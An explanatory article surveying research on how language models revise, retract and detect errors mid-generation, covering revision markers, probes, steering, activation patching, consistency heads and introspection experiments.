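# How language models backtrack and correct errors while generating an answer

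## How a model can revise text it cannot erase

Mid-generation revision happens when a language model retracts or replaces something it wrote earlier in the same answer, without being asked to. For example, a model solving an arithmetic problem may write a wrong product, continue for a sentence, then write "wait, that's wrong" and redo the multiplication. Language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and ordinarily cannot delete what they have written, so the wrong product stays in the answer and the model can correct it only by writing more text.

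*Backtracking* is a revision in which the model abandons one line of reasoning and takes another. A *retraction* is a statement that an answer just given is wrong, whether or not the model then gives a right one. Many revisions begin with a *revision marker*, a word or phrase such as "wait", "hmm" or "actually", but the same words also introduce re-checks that change nothing. A re-check that keeps the earlier answer is a *confirmatory reflection*, and one that turns a wrong answer into a right one is a *corrective reflection*.

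The habit varies with a model's training. A *base model* has had only pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. A *chat model* has been further trained to follow instructions. A *reasoning model* has been further trained to write long reasoning before it answers, and its reasoning can be very dense with these markers. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a single solution from a version of the open model OLMo-3 that contains "wait" 36 times.

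### Writing one token at a time

The model takes all the text so far and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, written p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁), of each token coming next given the text before it. A program then picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words, where "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which a setting called temperature can sharpen or flatten. In the toy example, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5 and to 0.95 at 0.1.

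An error can enter the text in two ways. The distribution may favour a wrong token, or it may favour the right one but sampling picks another. With greedy decoding, only the first can happen. In both cases the next step continues from text that includes the error, which is why Gat, Shaul and colleagues (2025) call the process "irrevocable" in *Corrector Sampling in Language Models*.

The model can look back at earlier tokens. For each token, each layer of the network computes a vector of numbers, the *hidden state*. Layers combine information across tokens through attention. An earlier draft of the same textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) gives a simplified form of attention as a weighted sum, aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼxⱼ, taken over all positions j up to and including i. The weight αᵢⱼ sets how much token j contributes to the new vector at token i. Every new token can therefore draw on the hidden states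 of all earlier tokens, including the mistaken ones. Because the sum has no terms for later positions, nothing written later can alter those earlier hidden states. A model can assess a finished step as a whole only at a token that comes after the step.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example. In one problem, Eliza works 45 hours, earning $10 an hour for the first 40 and 1.2 times that for overtime. The researchers had a second model alter the opening of an answer by LLaMA 3.3 70B, a chat model, so that the overtime multiplier became 1.5. The answer then gives an overtime rate of $15. In a sentence beginning "However", the model points out that the problem gives 1.2, not 1.5, and it recalculates the rate as $12. This makes Eliza's pay $460 instead of $475. The $15 line stays in the answer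 and in the model's context for every later token, so the correction works only if the later text uses the $12 rate.

Some experimental systems can replace or delete text they have already written. Gat and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters to predict a token from its neighbours on both sides, which let it resample recent tokens within a small window. They measured relative gains of 5% to 10% on common benchmarks. *Reviser* (2026) describes models that write through cursor actions, including Delete. In one test, all but 15 of 68,526 deletions removed the token written just before, a smaller change than abandoning a line of argument. Systems in wide use can neither resample nor delete tokens they have already written.

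### What an uncorrected error costs

Suppose an answer takes 50 steps and each step has a 2% chance of being wrong. If the model never repairs an error, the chance of an answer with no errors is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If it catches and fixes 70% of its errors, the error rate per step falls to 0.6%, and the chance of an error-free answer rises to 0.994⁵⁰, or about 74%. But re-checking can also introduce errors. If it also makes 1% of the correct steps wrong, the success rate per step becomes 0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.9842, and only about 45% of answers have no errors.

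| | Success per step | Clean answers after 50 steps | Length at which half of answers are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No re-checking | 0.98 | 36% | about 34 steps |
| Re-checking fixes 70% of errors | 0.994 | 74% | about 115 steps |
| Re-checking also spoils 1% of correct steps | 0.9842 | 45% | about 44 steps |

The last column uses a formula that *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives for tasks of many steps. With a success rate of p per step, a share s of attempts still succeeds at a length of ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so spoiling just over 1.4% of the correct steps cancels the whole benefit of catching 70% of the errors.

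The example assumes that every step has the same chance of failing, regardless of what happened before, and that any unrepaired error ruins the answer. It also assumes that all errors are equally easy to catch and that any repair comes immediately, before the mistake has spread. For their formula, Sinha and colleagues assume that step accuracy is constant and independent of earlier steps, and that the model does not correct itself. Their experiments then show that step accuracy does not stay constant. For example, it falls when the text already contains the model's own errors.

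In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the assumption that every token has the same error rate. They trace the popular form of the argument to a 2023 post by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who concluded that models which write token by token must fail on long outputs. They argue that most of the risk comes from a few key tokens, whose number grows more slowly than the text. If an answer has five key steps with a 10% error rate each and forty-five steps with no risk of error, its chance of being error-free is 59%, close to the 61% that a uniform rate of 1% would give. If the answer grows to 500 steps with the same five key ones, the chance is still 59%, while the uniform rate gives less than 1%. Their model combines other people's findings and nobody has yet fitted it to a benchmark, so it doesn't supply better numbers for the table. But it does suggest that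 a few well-placed revisions could matter more than constant re-checking.

### Measuring an alarm

Researchers use two kinds of evidence about revision: what the model computes and what it writes.

The simplest tool for studying the computation is a *probe*, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property such as "this answer is wrong" from hidden states. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), one probe flagged 200 calculations as wrong, and 178 of them were. Prompting the model to look again at the flagged steps fixed at most 11.8% of the real errors, so being able to read an error from the hidden states does not mean the model can fix it. A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It breaks hidden states into many learned features, or *latents*, that often have a recognisable meaning. Both tools show that information is present, but not that the model uses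 it. To test whether it does, researchers use *steering*, in which they add a chosen vector to the hidden states during generation and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

One way to evaluate a probe's scores is *AUROC*, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) report in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* that the probabilities the model Gemma 3 27B gave to its own answer tokens separated right from wrong trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.76.

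To study the written side, experimenters often use a *prefill*, text that they place at the start of a model's answer and that the model continues as its own. A prefill can contain a *planted error*, a mistake the experimenter inserted, as in the example of Eliza's overtime. Planting an error lets the experimenter control where the mistake is. But planted errors may be easier for a model to detect than its own, since it might never have written them. Silver and colleagues list this among the limits of their method.

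Kou and colleagues use planted errors to treat the revision marker as an alarm. They write a run of correct steps, make a copy with one arithmetic error, let the model continue both, and record whether a marker turns up within two sentences. The *hit rate* is the share of erroneous prefixes that a marker follows. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of clean ones. Two numbers from signal detection theory summarise the pair, with z converting a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve:

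- *Sensitivity*, d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), measures how well the alarm separates errors from correct steps. Zero means it does not separate them at all.
- *Criterion*, c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)], measures how reluctant the alarm is to fire. A negative value means it fires readily.

Before reinforcement learning, an OLMo-3 model wrote "wait" after 47.1% of the prefixes with an error and 19.9% of the clean ones. Afterward, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%. The model's ability to distinguish the two kinds of prefix, measured by d′, rose from 0.77 to 1.29. Its threshold for writing "wait", measured by c, fell from 0.46 to 0.01, which means it wrote the word more readily overall.

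These figures are a problem for anyone who counts markers. At the later rates, if 2% of 1,000 steps are wrong, the 20 errors set off about 15 alarms and the 980 correct steps set off about 249, so about 94% of the alarms follow a correct step. Natural steps won't match the test's rates exactly, but even if they differ considerably, an alarm that is sensitive to errors will still produce mostly confirmatory reflections when errors are rare.

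### Correction on request, and correction without words

Much of the older literature on self-correction studies a different situation, in which the model reviews its answer in response to a new prompt after finishing it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this without telling the models whether their answers were correct. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. Earlier studies that reported gains had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising.

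The blanket verdict has not held up. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, ran a second pass on 29 open models and found both large gains and losses. As in the 50-step example, the change in accuracy is (1 − A) × recovery rate − A × harm rate, where A is the share of answers that were right at first, the recovery rate is the share of wrong answers repaired, and the harm rate is the share of right answers spoiled. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, both repaired 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model spoiled 19.1% of its right answers but still gained 25.5 points, because few of its answers were right at first. The larger one spoiled only 5.4% but lost 1.1 points, because most of its answers were already right. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) reports the most consistent gains on tasks where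 answers are easy to verify.

None of this explains how a model comes to revise unprompted, for which its own next-token distribution has to give "wait" or "however" a higher probability than the next line of working. In a second turn, by contrast, the user decides that a re-check will happen, and the wording of the request can push the model toward changing its answer.

At the other extreme, some corrections happen while the model is computing a single token and never appear in the text. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) confirms the effect for individual attention heads, the units within such a layer, and finds it imperfect. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in undamaged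 models. Each layer adds a vector to a running total, and in five of the seven model families they studied, a layer's vector tends to point partly against the one added by the layer just before it, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would be exact opposition). The part that is reversed need not correspond to any mistake. These findings matter here mainly as a caution about method, since a feature that researchers read from one layer may be partly cancelled by the next.

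### Three explanations and what they predict

The first candidate is *internal error detection*, in which the hidden states come to carry information that something is wrong, and this makes a revision more likely. Under greedy decoding, however, the model has just written the token it rated most probable, so it is unclear how the same ratings could show that the token was a mistake. Kumaran and colleagues answer with a distinction from decision neuroscience. In a first-order system, confidence is the strength of the signal that produced the choice, so it always favours that choice. A second-order system has a partly independent evaluation, which can count against the choice. In a language model, this evaluation could form just after the answer is complete, when attention can take in the question and answer together. Similarly, a person may fail to recall a name yet recognise that the name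 they came up with is wrong.

If detection drives revision, markers should follow errors more often than correct steps, a probe should find the signal before the marker appears, and changing the signal should change how often the model revises. Revisions should also cluster where the model's leaning toward an answer shifts. The evidence on clustering is mixed so far. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that reconsiderations on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were twice as frequent shortly after a probe's confidence in the leading answer moved by 20%, but it reports no such trend on the science questions of GPQA-D.

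The rival account is that revision is a *learned style of writing*. Some worked solutions contain "wait" and "let me double-check", and the model reproduces the pattern whether or not anything is wrong. In its pure form, this account predicts a d′ of zero. It also predicts that banning the words should reduce accuracy only slightly, and that changing the style of the preceding text should change how often the model revises, even when the text is equally correct. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested the ban on two small reasoning models by setting the probability of the listed words to zero. The larger model's score rose from 38.7% to 41.5% on the MMLU-Pro exam and fell from 91.2% to 89.5% on GSM8K. The smaller model's score fell from 15.1% to 10.1% on competition problems. The list went well beyond revision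 markers, including words such as "Let" and "Using", and the models often continued to check their work in other words. The result therefore suggests that the banned words aren't necessary, but it doesn't show whether some internal process still registers errors.

A single word may do both jobs. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts each "wait" by whether it comes before or after the probability of the answer jumps. The earlier ones tend to extend or reconsider the reasoning, while the later ones mostly double-check a solution the model has already reached. The style account predicts the later group, but a model cautiously checking its work would produce it too.

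*Training on text that contains revisions* is a different kind of explanation because it concerns where the markers come from. If it is correct, the markers should appear when such text enters the training data and stay rare without it. One stage where such text may enter is *mid-training*, which follows general pretraining and uses selected data, often mathematics, code and worked reasoning. Kou and colleagues found that *zero-RL*, which is reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model without first fine-tuning it on reasoning examples, almost never produces "wait" in models that had never used it. This is consistent with the explanation. Some readers took the "aha moment" in DeepSeek's R1 work to show that zero-RL regularly does this, which would have been evidence against the explanation.

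Detection and style, by contrast, are claims about what triggers a revision in the finished model. The origin of a habit does not determine what later triggers it. In OLMo-3, "wait" became frequent during mid-training, and it now follows planted errors about three times as often as clean steps. That link is too strong for pure style, but a false-alarm rate of one in four is too high for a clean detector. A positive d′ also does not show what triggers the revision. In Eliza's case, the model could have judged that the reasoning was wrong, or only registered that the 1.5 in its answer did not match the 1.2 in the question.

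## How a model registers an error in what it has just written

If a chat model answers a trivia question wrongly and is then asked whether the answer is correct, it will sometimes reject the answer and occasionally give the right one. Under greedy decoding, this is hard to explain on a first-order account, in which the model's confidence comes from the token probabilities that selected the answer, because those probabilities still favour it. On a second-order account, the model evaluates the finished answer separately and can rank another one higher.

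Suppose a model gives "Lyon" a probability of 0.4 and three other cities 0.2 each. Greedy decoding picks Lyon. A first-order system can register doubt, because 0.4 means that the answer is more likely wrong than right, but it has no basis for switching, because each of the other cities is less likely. Kumaran and colleagues make the stronger claim that a purely first-order system cannot conclude that it made an error. This is true when there are only two options, but with more options, the most likely answer can still be more likely wrong than right. A model's doubt about its answer is therefore not enough to establish a second-order evaluation. The better test is whether some other signal predicts which answers the model will reject, after controlling for the token probabilities.

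The two accounts may also describe different parts of one system. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the gap between the scores of competing answers provides a measure of confidence tied to the choice itself, while the confidence a model states in words may involve further computation.

### The newline after the answer

If there is a second evaluation, it must happen at a point in the text where the whole answer is available. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), an earlier paper from the same group, looked for such a point by blocking attention between selected tokens. Information about confidence flowed from the answer tokens to the first token after the answer, and from there to the confidence rating the model later wrote. In these prompts, the first token after the answer is a newline that comes before the request for a rating,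 so its hidden state cannot depend on that request.

Kumaran and colleagues then tested whether the same hidden state helps a model detect errors. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, using greedy decoding. The researchers instructed it not to reason, so its answers were typically one to three tokens long. The model also rated its confidence on a ten-step scale. In a second prompt, the researchers showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was correct, "Y" or "N". In a third prompt, they asked what it now believed the correct answer was.

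Accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first answer to 79.2% on the last. The model rejected 32% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones. Its judgments therefore separate errors from correct answers fairly well (d′ = 1.67), but it is strongly biased toward endorsing what it has written. About five in six of the answers it rejected were wrong.

The model changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had endorsed. Only about a third of these 856 changed answers became right, and this proportion was roughly the same whether or not the model had first rejected the answer.

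The first-order account fits these data poorly. Among the wrong answers, token probabilities did not predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.481), but the model's stated confidence did (0.737). A probe on the newline's hidden state did better still, scoring 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of the model's visible outputs. These figures measure how well each signal predicts the model's own verdict on an answer, not whether the answer is correct.

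Predicting which changed answers would become right was much harder. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.614, and the visible outputs together reached 0.475, which is no better than guessing. So the newline holds only a little information about whether the model can repair an error. In a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe reached 0.774 and the visible outputs reached 0.568.

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers took 1,000 questions and replaced the input vectors of the answer tokens with averages. The model could then no longer tell what the answer was, and its d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They next used *activation patching*, restoring the original hidden state at one token and one layer. Restoring the newline at layer 30 raised d′ to 0.89, recovering about 74% of the loss. Restoring the token after the newline had no effect, even though a probe could predict the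 model's verdict from that token too.

Removing only the newline's information had no effect. Removing only the last answer token's information lowered d′ at layer 27 to 0.82, while removing both tokens' information lowered it to 0.31. The two tokens therefore seem to carry copies of the same evaluation, either of which the model can use.

In all of this, Gemma was responding to requests from the researchers, who asked it to verify the answer and then asked again what the answer was. They also took the hidden states from the verification prompt, in which the model reads its answer back as part of the input. The experiment therefore shows that an error signal is available and that the model can use it when asked for a verdict, but it includes no case of the model revising an answer unprompted. Kumaran and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning models have learned to act on the same signal partway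 through their reasoning.

The term "error signal" may overstate how well a model's confidence tracks correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later choose between submitting the answer to a user and saying "I don't know". Across four non-reasoning models and two question sets, verbal confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones only weakly, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65. They predicted the later choice better, by 0.05 to 0.26. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 and had no consistent advantage in predicting the choice.

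In two Gemma models, the hidden state just after the answer already predicted whether the model would stand by that answer. The part of the state related to this choice was almost unrelated to the part that tracked correctness, so the state may reflect how ready the model is to stand by an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right. Low readiness could still trigger a revision, but such revisions would coincide with errors less reliably than those triggered by an estimate of correctness.

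### Comparing one number with another

A model can check a short trivia answer only against what is stored in its weights. Worked arithmetic, by contrast, often contains the same number twice, so a model could catch some errors by detecting that the two copies differ. The correction of Eliza's overtime rate may have happened this way.

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found that small models do something very similar. They tested four chat models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on short word problems that required adding two single-digit numbers. Each problem came with a solution that stated the sum and then repeated it as the final answer, as in "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." They changed one of the two 13s to another number, such as 16, and had the model judge whether the solution was valid.

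To find the parts of the network responsible, the researchers estimated how much the verdict would change if they swapped each connection's values between a version with an error and one without. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce the models' behaviour. They included attention heads in the lower and middle layers that attended strongly from one number to the other when the digits matched. The researchers call these *consistency heads*.

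This kind of check can miss an error that appears in both places. In "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", for example, the two numbers agree. Qwen-2.5-1.5B classified about 60% of cases correctly when only one number was wrong, but only 12.4% when the same wrong number appeared twice. All four models had serious difficulty with these cases. The researchers took the outputs of six consistency heads from a prompt in which the numbers disagreed and inserted them into a prompt in which the numbers agreed. This was enough to control whether Qwen-2.5-1.5B detected the error.

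Every model predicted the right sum for all of the equations, so poor arithmetic didn't cause the failure. But a probe could read the correct sum only in the higher layers, while the comparison took place in lower ones. An attention head reads the hidden states of earlier tokens at its own depth, so a head in a middle layer cannot use a result that exists only in the upper layers, even if the model computed that result several tokens ago.

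Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by copying the hidden state from layer 22 at the first digit of the sum and adding it to layer 1 at the second digit. Accuracy on the repeated errors improved by around 81%, with no marked loss on the cases where only the sum was wrong. A model has no such shortcut in normal use, but it can achieve something similar by writing the calculation out again. The new result enters the bottom layer as an ordinary token, so the consistency heads can compare it with the old one. This may be one reason a written re-check can catch an error that one done without writing misses.

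The blind spot is likely to matter more for a model's own mistakes than for errors planted by experimenters. A model that miscalculates a sum will usually repeat the wrong result in the next sentence, so the two copies agree, whereas an experimenter who changes a single number creates the mismatch that these heads detect. However, all the evidence for this mechanism comes from small models and single-digit sums, and larger models may have other ways to check.

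### Comparing the answer with an earlier prediction

A model could also compare what it has written with what it had been about to write. The hidden states just before a word contain a prediction of that word, and later tokens can attend to those states. In 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether Claude models use this information.

In one experiment, a researcher showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then prefilled the model's reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it or had said it by accident. Models usually called it an accident. They could have concluded this by rereading the sentence and finding that "bread" did not fit, or by consulting their earlier prediction, in which "bread" was unlikely.

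To tell these apart, Lindsey left the text unchanged and added a vector representing "bread" to the hidden states before the prefilled word. Claude Opus 4.1 then said less often that the word was unintended, and sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it. Adding the vector afterwards, while the model was reading the question about its intention, had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended at least partly on what it had computed before the word appeared.

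This check can catch a planted error or an unlucky draw during sampling, because in both cases the text differs from what the model predicted. Under greedy decoding, however, the model's own mistakes match its predictions, so the check would miss them. As in the trivia study, the model judged the text only because someone asked it to.

In a companion experiment, Lindsey tested whether a model can report a disturbance to its internal state. The experimenter tells the model that he may inject a "thought", adds the vector for some concept to its hidden states, and asks whether it notices anything and, if so, what. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. When there was one, Qwen reported it in 3.6% to 53.9%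 of its coherent responses, depending on the layer, and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. Both models named the right concept far less often, at most about 14% of the time.

The wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. Three quarters of Qwen's were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Other results point the same way:

- Having the model say the injected word earlier in the conversation helped it to name the concept more than it helped it to notice the injection.
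- When the researchers stopped injecting before the model began its reply, Qwen noticed the injection about as often, but at middle and later layers it mentioned the right concept much less.
- Wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply, while right ones tended to come later, in some settings after about 43 words.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is. Their controls call for some caution, because injection also made the model more likely to report odd experiences in general. At one setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. The rate for the real question was higher, at least at the layers where this bias was weakest. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues likewise found moderate detection rates and no false positives, and they traced the ability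 largely to training after pretraining.

Neither of these papers tests whether the alarm responds to the model's own errors, and a concept vector that a researcher adds to the hidden states is very different from a miscalculation. If a similar alarm does respond to errors in reasoning, it could prompt a "wait" without indicating what went wrong. The model would then have to go back over the text to find the mistake, and it might pick the wrong step or find nothing.

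### Signals that don't change the answer

In all the experiments so far, someone asks the model for a verdict. The results look worse when the model has to monitor its own work as it writes. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four chat models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solve maths problems and state after every step, as percentages, how confident they were that the step was correct and that everything so far was correct. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, located the first error in each wrong solution, which gave 2,017 errors to examine.

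At the first error, average confidence that the solution was still on track ranged from 95.1% to 99.9%, depending on the model. Confidence dropped by ten points or more at 8.7% of first errors in Llama-3.1-8B and at no more than 1.6% in the other three models. When Theron compared steps at the same position in a solution, confidence distinguished sound steps from those at or after an error with an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.561. The format may partly explain this, since a model that has written "95%" after four steps has a strong pattern to continue on the fifth. Theron measured only the written percentages, so the hidden states could still have held a better signal.

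Theron then changed the percentages. When 10% instead of 95% was written at the wrong step, the models reached the right answer more often, by 3.7 to 22.5 points. When 10% was written after a correct step, they often abandoned sound reasoning, and success fell by as much as 22.8 points. These models respond readily to written doubt, but they rarely produce it at the right moment themselves.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained probes on models' hidden states to predict whether a complete solution had reached the wrong answer. They used 100 competition maths problems for training and 200 others for testing. The paper's headline AUROC of 0.95 is for one model, Qwen2.5-3B. Across the five models with results on the separate test problems, AUROC ranges from 0.724 to 0.956. The text gave little sign of the errors, with stated confidence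 averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

The researchers tried to use this signal to improve answers in four ways, on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B:

- *Steering away from the "error" direction* during generation improved accuracy by at most 4 points, and the strongest setting cost the smaller model 6.
- *Choosing among 12 sampled solutions* by the lowest error score gave the smaller model 62% accuracy. Taking the most common answer gave 75%.
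- *Prompting for a second attempt* lowered accuracy by 3 points when the models always retried. Retrying only the solutions known to be wrong gained 1 point.
- *Patching hidden states* from a right solution into a new attempt made the output incoherent. An equal blend of the two reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

One variant of the last experiment looks like an exception, because subtracting the error direction raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%. All the fractions in that column are multiples of one fifteenth, so the model probably solved only two more problems.

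Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal", but their results support only the narrower claim that steering the model along this direction does not improve its reasoning. They measured accuracy but not how often the model said "wait" or changed course, and a signal could trigger a revision that still gives a wrong answer. Experiments that steer a model's belief in its answer, or a "critique vector", test more directly whether an internal signal can trigger revision.

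In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested whether a probe could detect an error in the text and whether it could predict that the error would spoil the final answer. They built arithmetic problems of two to four steps, each in a clean version and a version with a wrong result planted in an earlier step. In all five model variants, a probe distinguished the two versions with an AUROC above 0.98. The same probe's AUROC for predicting which planted errors would turn a right final answer into a wrong one was between 0.47 and 0.53.

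When the probe was trained on four types of error and tested on a fifth, its AUROC stayed above 0.91, so the high figure doesn't come only from recognising particular mistakes. But most of the signal appeared after a single layer of the network. Judging by the arithmetic circuits in *The Validation Gap*, that is far too early for the model to have redone the calculation. The probe is more likely detecting that a number does not fit the numbers around it.

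The models made no visible use of this information. The four non-reasoning variants never hedged in 258 answers each. When the researchers had a model regenerate the suspect step, the probe's alarm rate fell from almost 100% to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy did not improve. The evidence that the probe cannot predict failure is weaker than the evidence that it detects errors. The models solved only 23% to 31% of the clean problems, and the planted errors reduced this by just 4 to 8 points, so there were probably few answers that the errors had made wrong for the probe to predict. Goel and colleagues claim only that the information is readable, not that the model uses or ignores it.

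### Error or difficulty

A probe can predict wrong answers without detecting any errors. Models get hard problems wrong more often than easy ones, so a probe that had learned to recognise hard problems would achieve a good AUROC on a set that mixes the two, even before the model had made a mistake. Yuan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.787 from the first step of a solution alone, and take this to mean that the model is aware of the error early. The result is explained at least as well by the probe recognising hard problems, because many of the solutions will not have gone wrong by the first step.

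Comparing right and wrong solutions to the same problem can rule this out. For this comparison, Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and kept the problems that had both right and wrong solutions. The last column of the table gives the difference between the average error scores of wrong and right solutions, in standard deviations.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC on separate test problems | Difference within the same problem |
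|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.724 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.956 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.737 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | not reported | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.811 | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.852 | −0.30 |

Three models show a moderate difference, so their probes detect something besides problem difficulty. The difference nearly vanishes in the 14B model. It is reversed in the last model, the only one trained for long reasoning, but that result is based on 14 problems and is not statistically significant. For Qwen2.5-3B, a difference of 0.55 corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.65 if the scores follow a normal distribution, well below 0.956. Much of the 0.956 therefore probably reflects which problem the model was working on. This would also explain the failure to choose well among 12 solutions, since a measure of difficulty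 cannot rank solutions to the same problem.

Two other studies control better for question difficulty. Goel and colleagues compared each corrupted problem with its uncorrupted version, but they planted the errors themselves. Kumaran and colleagues studied the model's own errors and estimated how well Gemma knew each answer by sampling 20 responses to every question. After they controlled for this estimate, the newline still predicted at least as well which answers the model would change and which changes would succeed. The direction that predicted the verdict was also almost exactly at right angles to the one that predicted knowledge of the answer. This is the best evidence here that a model registers something about its own answer beyond the difficulty of the question, but the answers were only a few tokens long and involved no reasoning.

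The most careful test on long reasoning is *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), which studied the 4B and 8B versions of Qwen3 in reasoning mode on hard maths problems. The study cut each wrong solution at many points and had the model continue several times from each point, to see whether it could still reach the right answer. The failures fell into three kinds. In some, the model could not reach the right answer even from the start. In others, it could still do so up to the end, so another attempt might have succeeded. In the rest, it could reach the right answer until a particular step and almost never afterwards.

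More than half of the failures were on problems that were out of reach from the start, so a measure of difficulty alone could predict many of them. A probe trained on the hidden states to predict whether the final answer was right reached an AUROC of 0.81 in both models. A classifier using only text features, such as length and the frequency of checking or backtracking sentences, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. The hidden states therefore added some information beyond the text features, but the improvement was smaller than the 0.05 margin the researchers had set in advance.

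The probe was also weakest where a revision could have helped most. In the 8B model, it gave a passing score to 81% of the failed solutions that a single step had made unrecoverable, compared with 47% of those still recoverable at the end. A second probe, trained differently on the same hidden states, ranked these two kinds of failure in the opposite order. Conclusions drawn from a probe about a model's errors can therefore depend heavily on how researchers train the probe.

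Finding the decisive step was harder still. These steps typically come 70% to 75% of the way through a solution, so Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that picks a step at a fixed fraction of the solution's length. For the 4B model, a probe trained specifically to find the step did not beat this rule in any of ten runs. Averaging several such probes did beat it, but only under one of two training settings. The one probe they tried for this task on the 8B model did worse than the rule.

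These negative results have limits. The labels came from a small number of continuations at every second step, and for about half of the solutions, the hidden state recorded for the final step came from an earlier one. A better probe might succeed, and other probes take a different approach by tracking how a model's belief in an answer shifts during natural reasoning. There is one positive sign in the same data. In the 8B model, the predicted chance of success was lower at the decisive step than at other steps at a similar position in the same solution, so the difficulty of the problem cannot explain the difference. The researchers detected no such drop in the 4B model, but they had only about a tenth as many cases.

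## Retraction and recovery in chat models

Chat models rarely take back part of an answer unless asked. Unlike reasoning models, they don't habitually write "wait" after correct steps, so the cause of a revision is easier to find. Researchers have studied such revisions after models gave false factual answers and after the researchers deliberately pushed answers off topic.

### Wrong answers that a model could recognise

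A chat model asked to name a politician born in New York City may answer "Hillary Clinton", even though it may correctly answer "Chicago" when asked in a separate conversation where Clinton was born. The model therefore has the knowledge to reject its own answer. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) collected such answers from three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to find out how often models reject them unprompted.

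The researchers used two kinds of question. Birthplace questions ask for a person with a given profession and place of birth. Parent questions name a parent, such as Joe Jackson, and ask for a child, which models find harder than naming a celebrity's parents. The researchers sampled answers from each model and then asked it verification questions, such as where the person it had named was born. They kept a wrong answer only if the model's replies showed that it did not fit the original question, and a right answer only if the model got all the verification questions right. Because the models gave few right answers, the researchers added more right answers from the reference data.

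The researchers then prefilled the model's response with each answer and let the model continue. Another model judged whether the continuation acknowledged that the answer did not fit the question, and it agreed with a human on 77 of 80 examples. The standard is fairly loose because stating a conflicting fact is enough. If a model says a football manager comes from Sydney and then adds that he was born in Melbourne, this counts as a retraction even if the model never writes "that's wrong".

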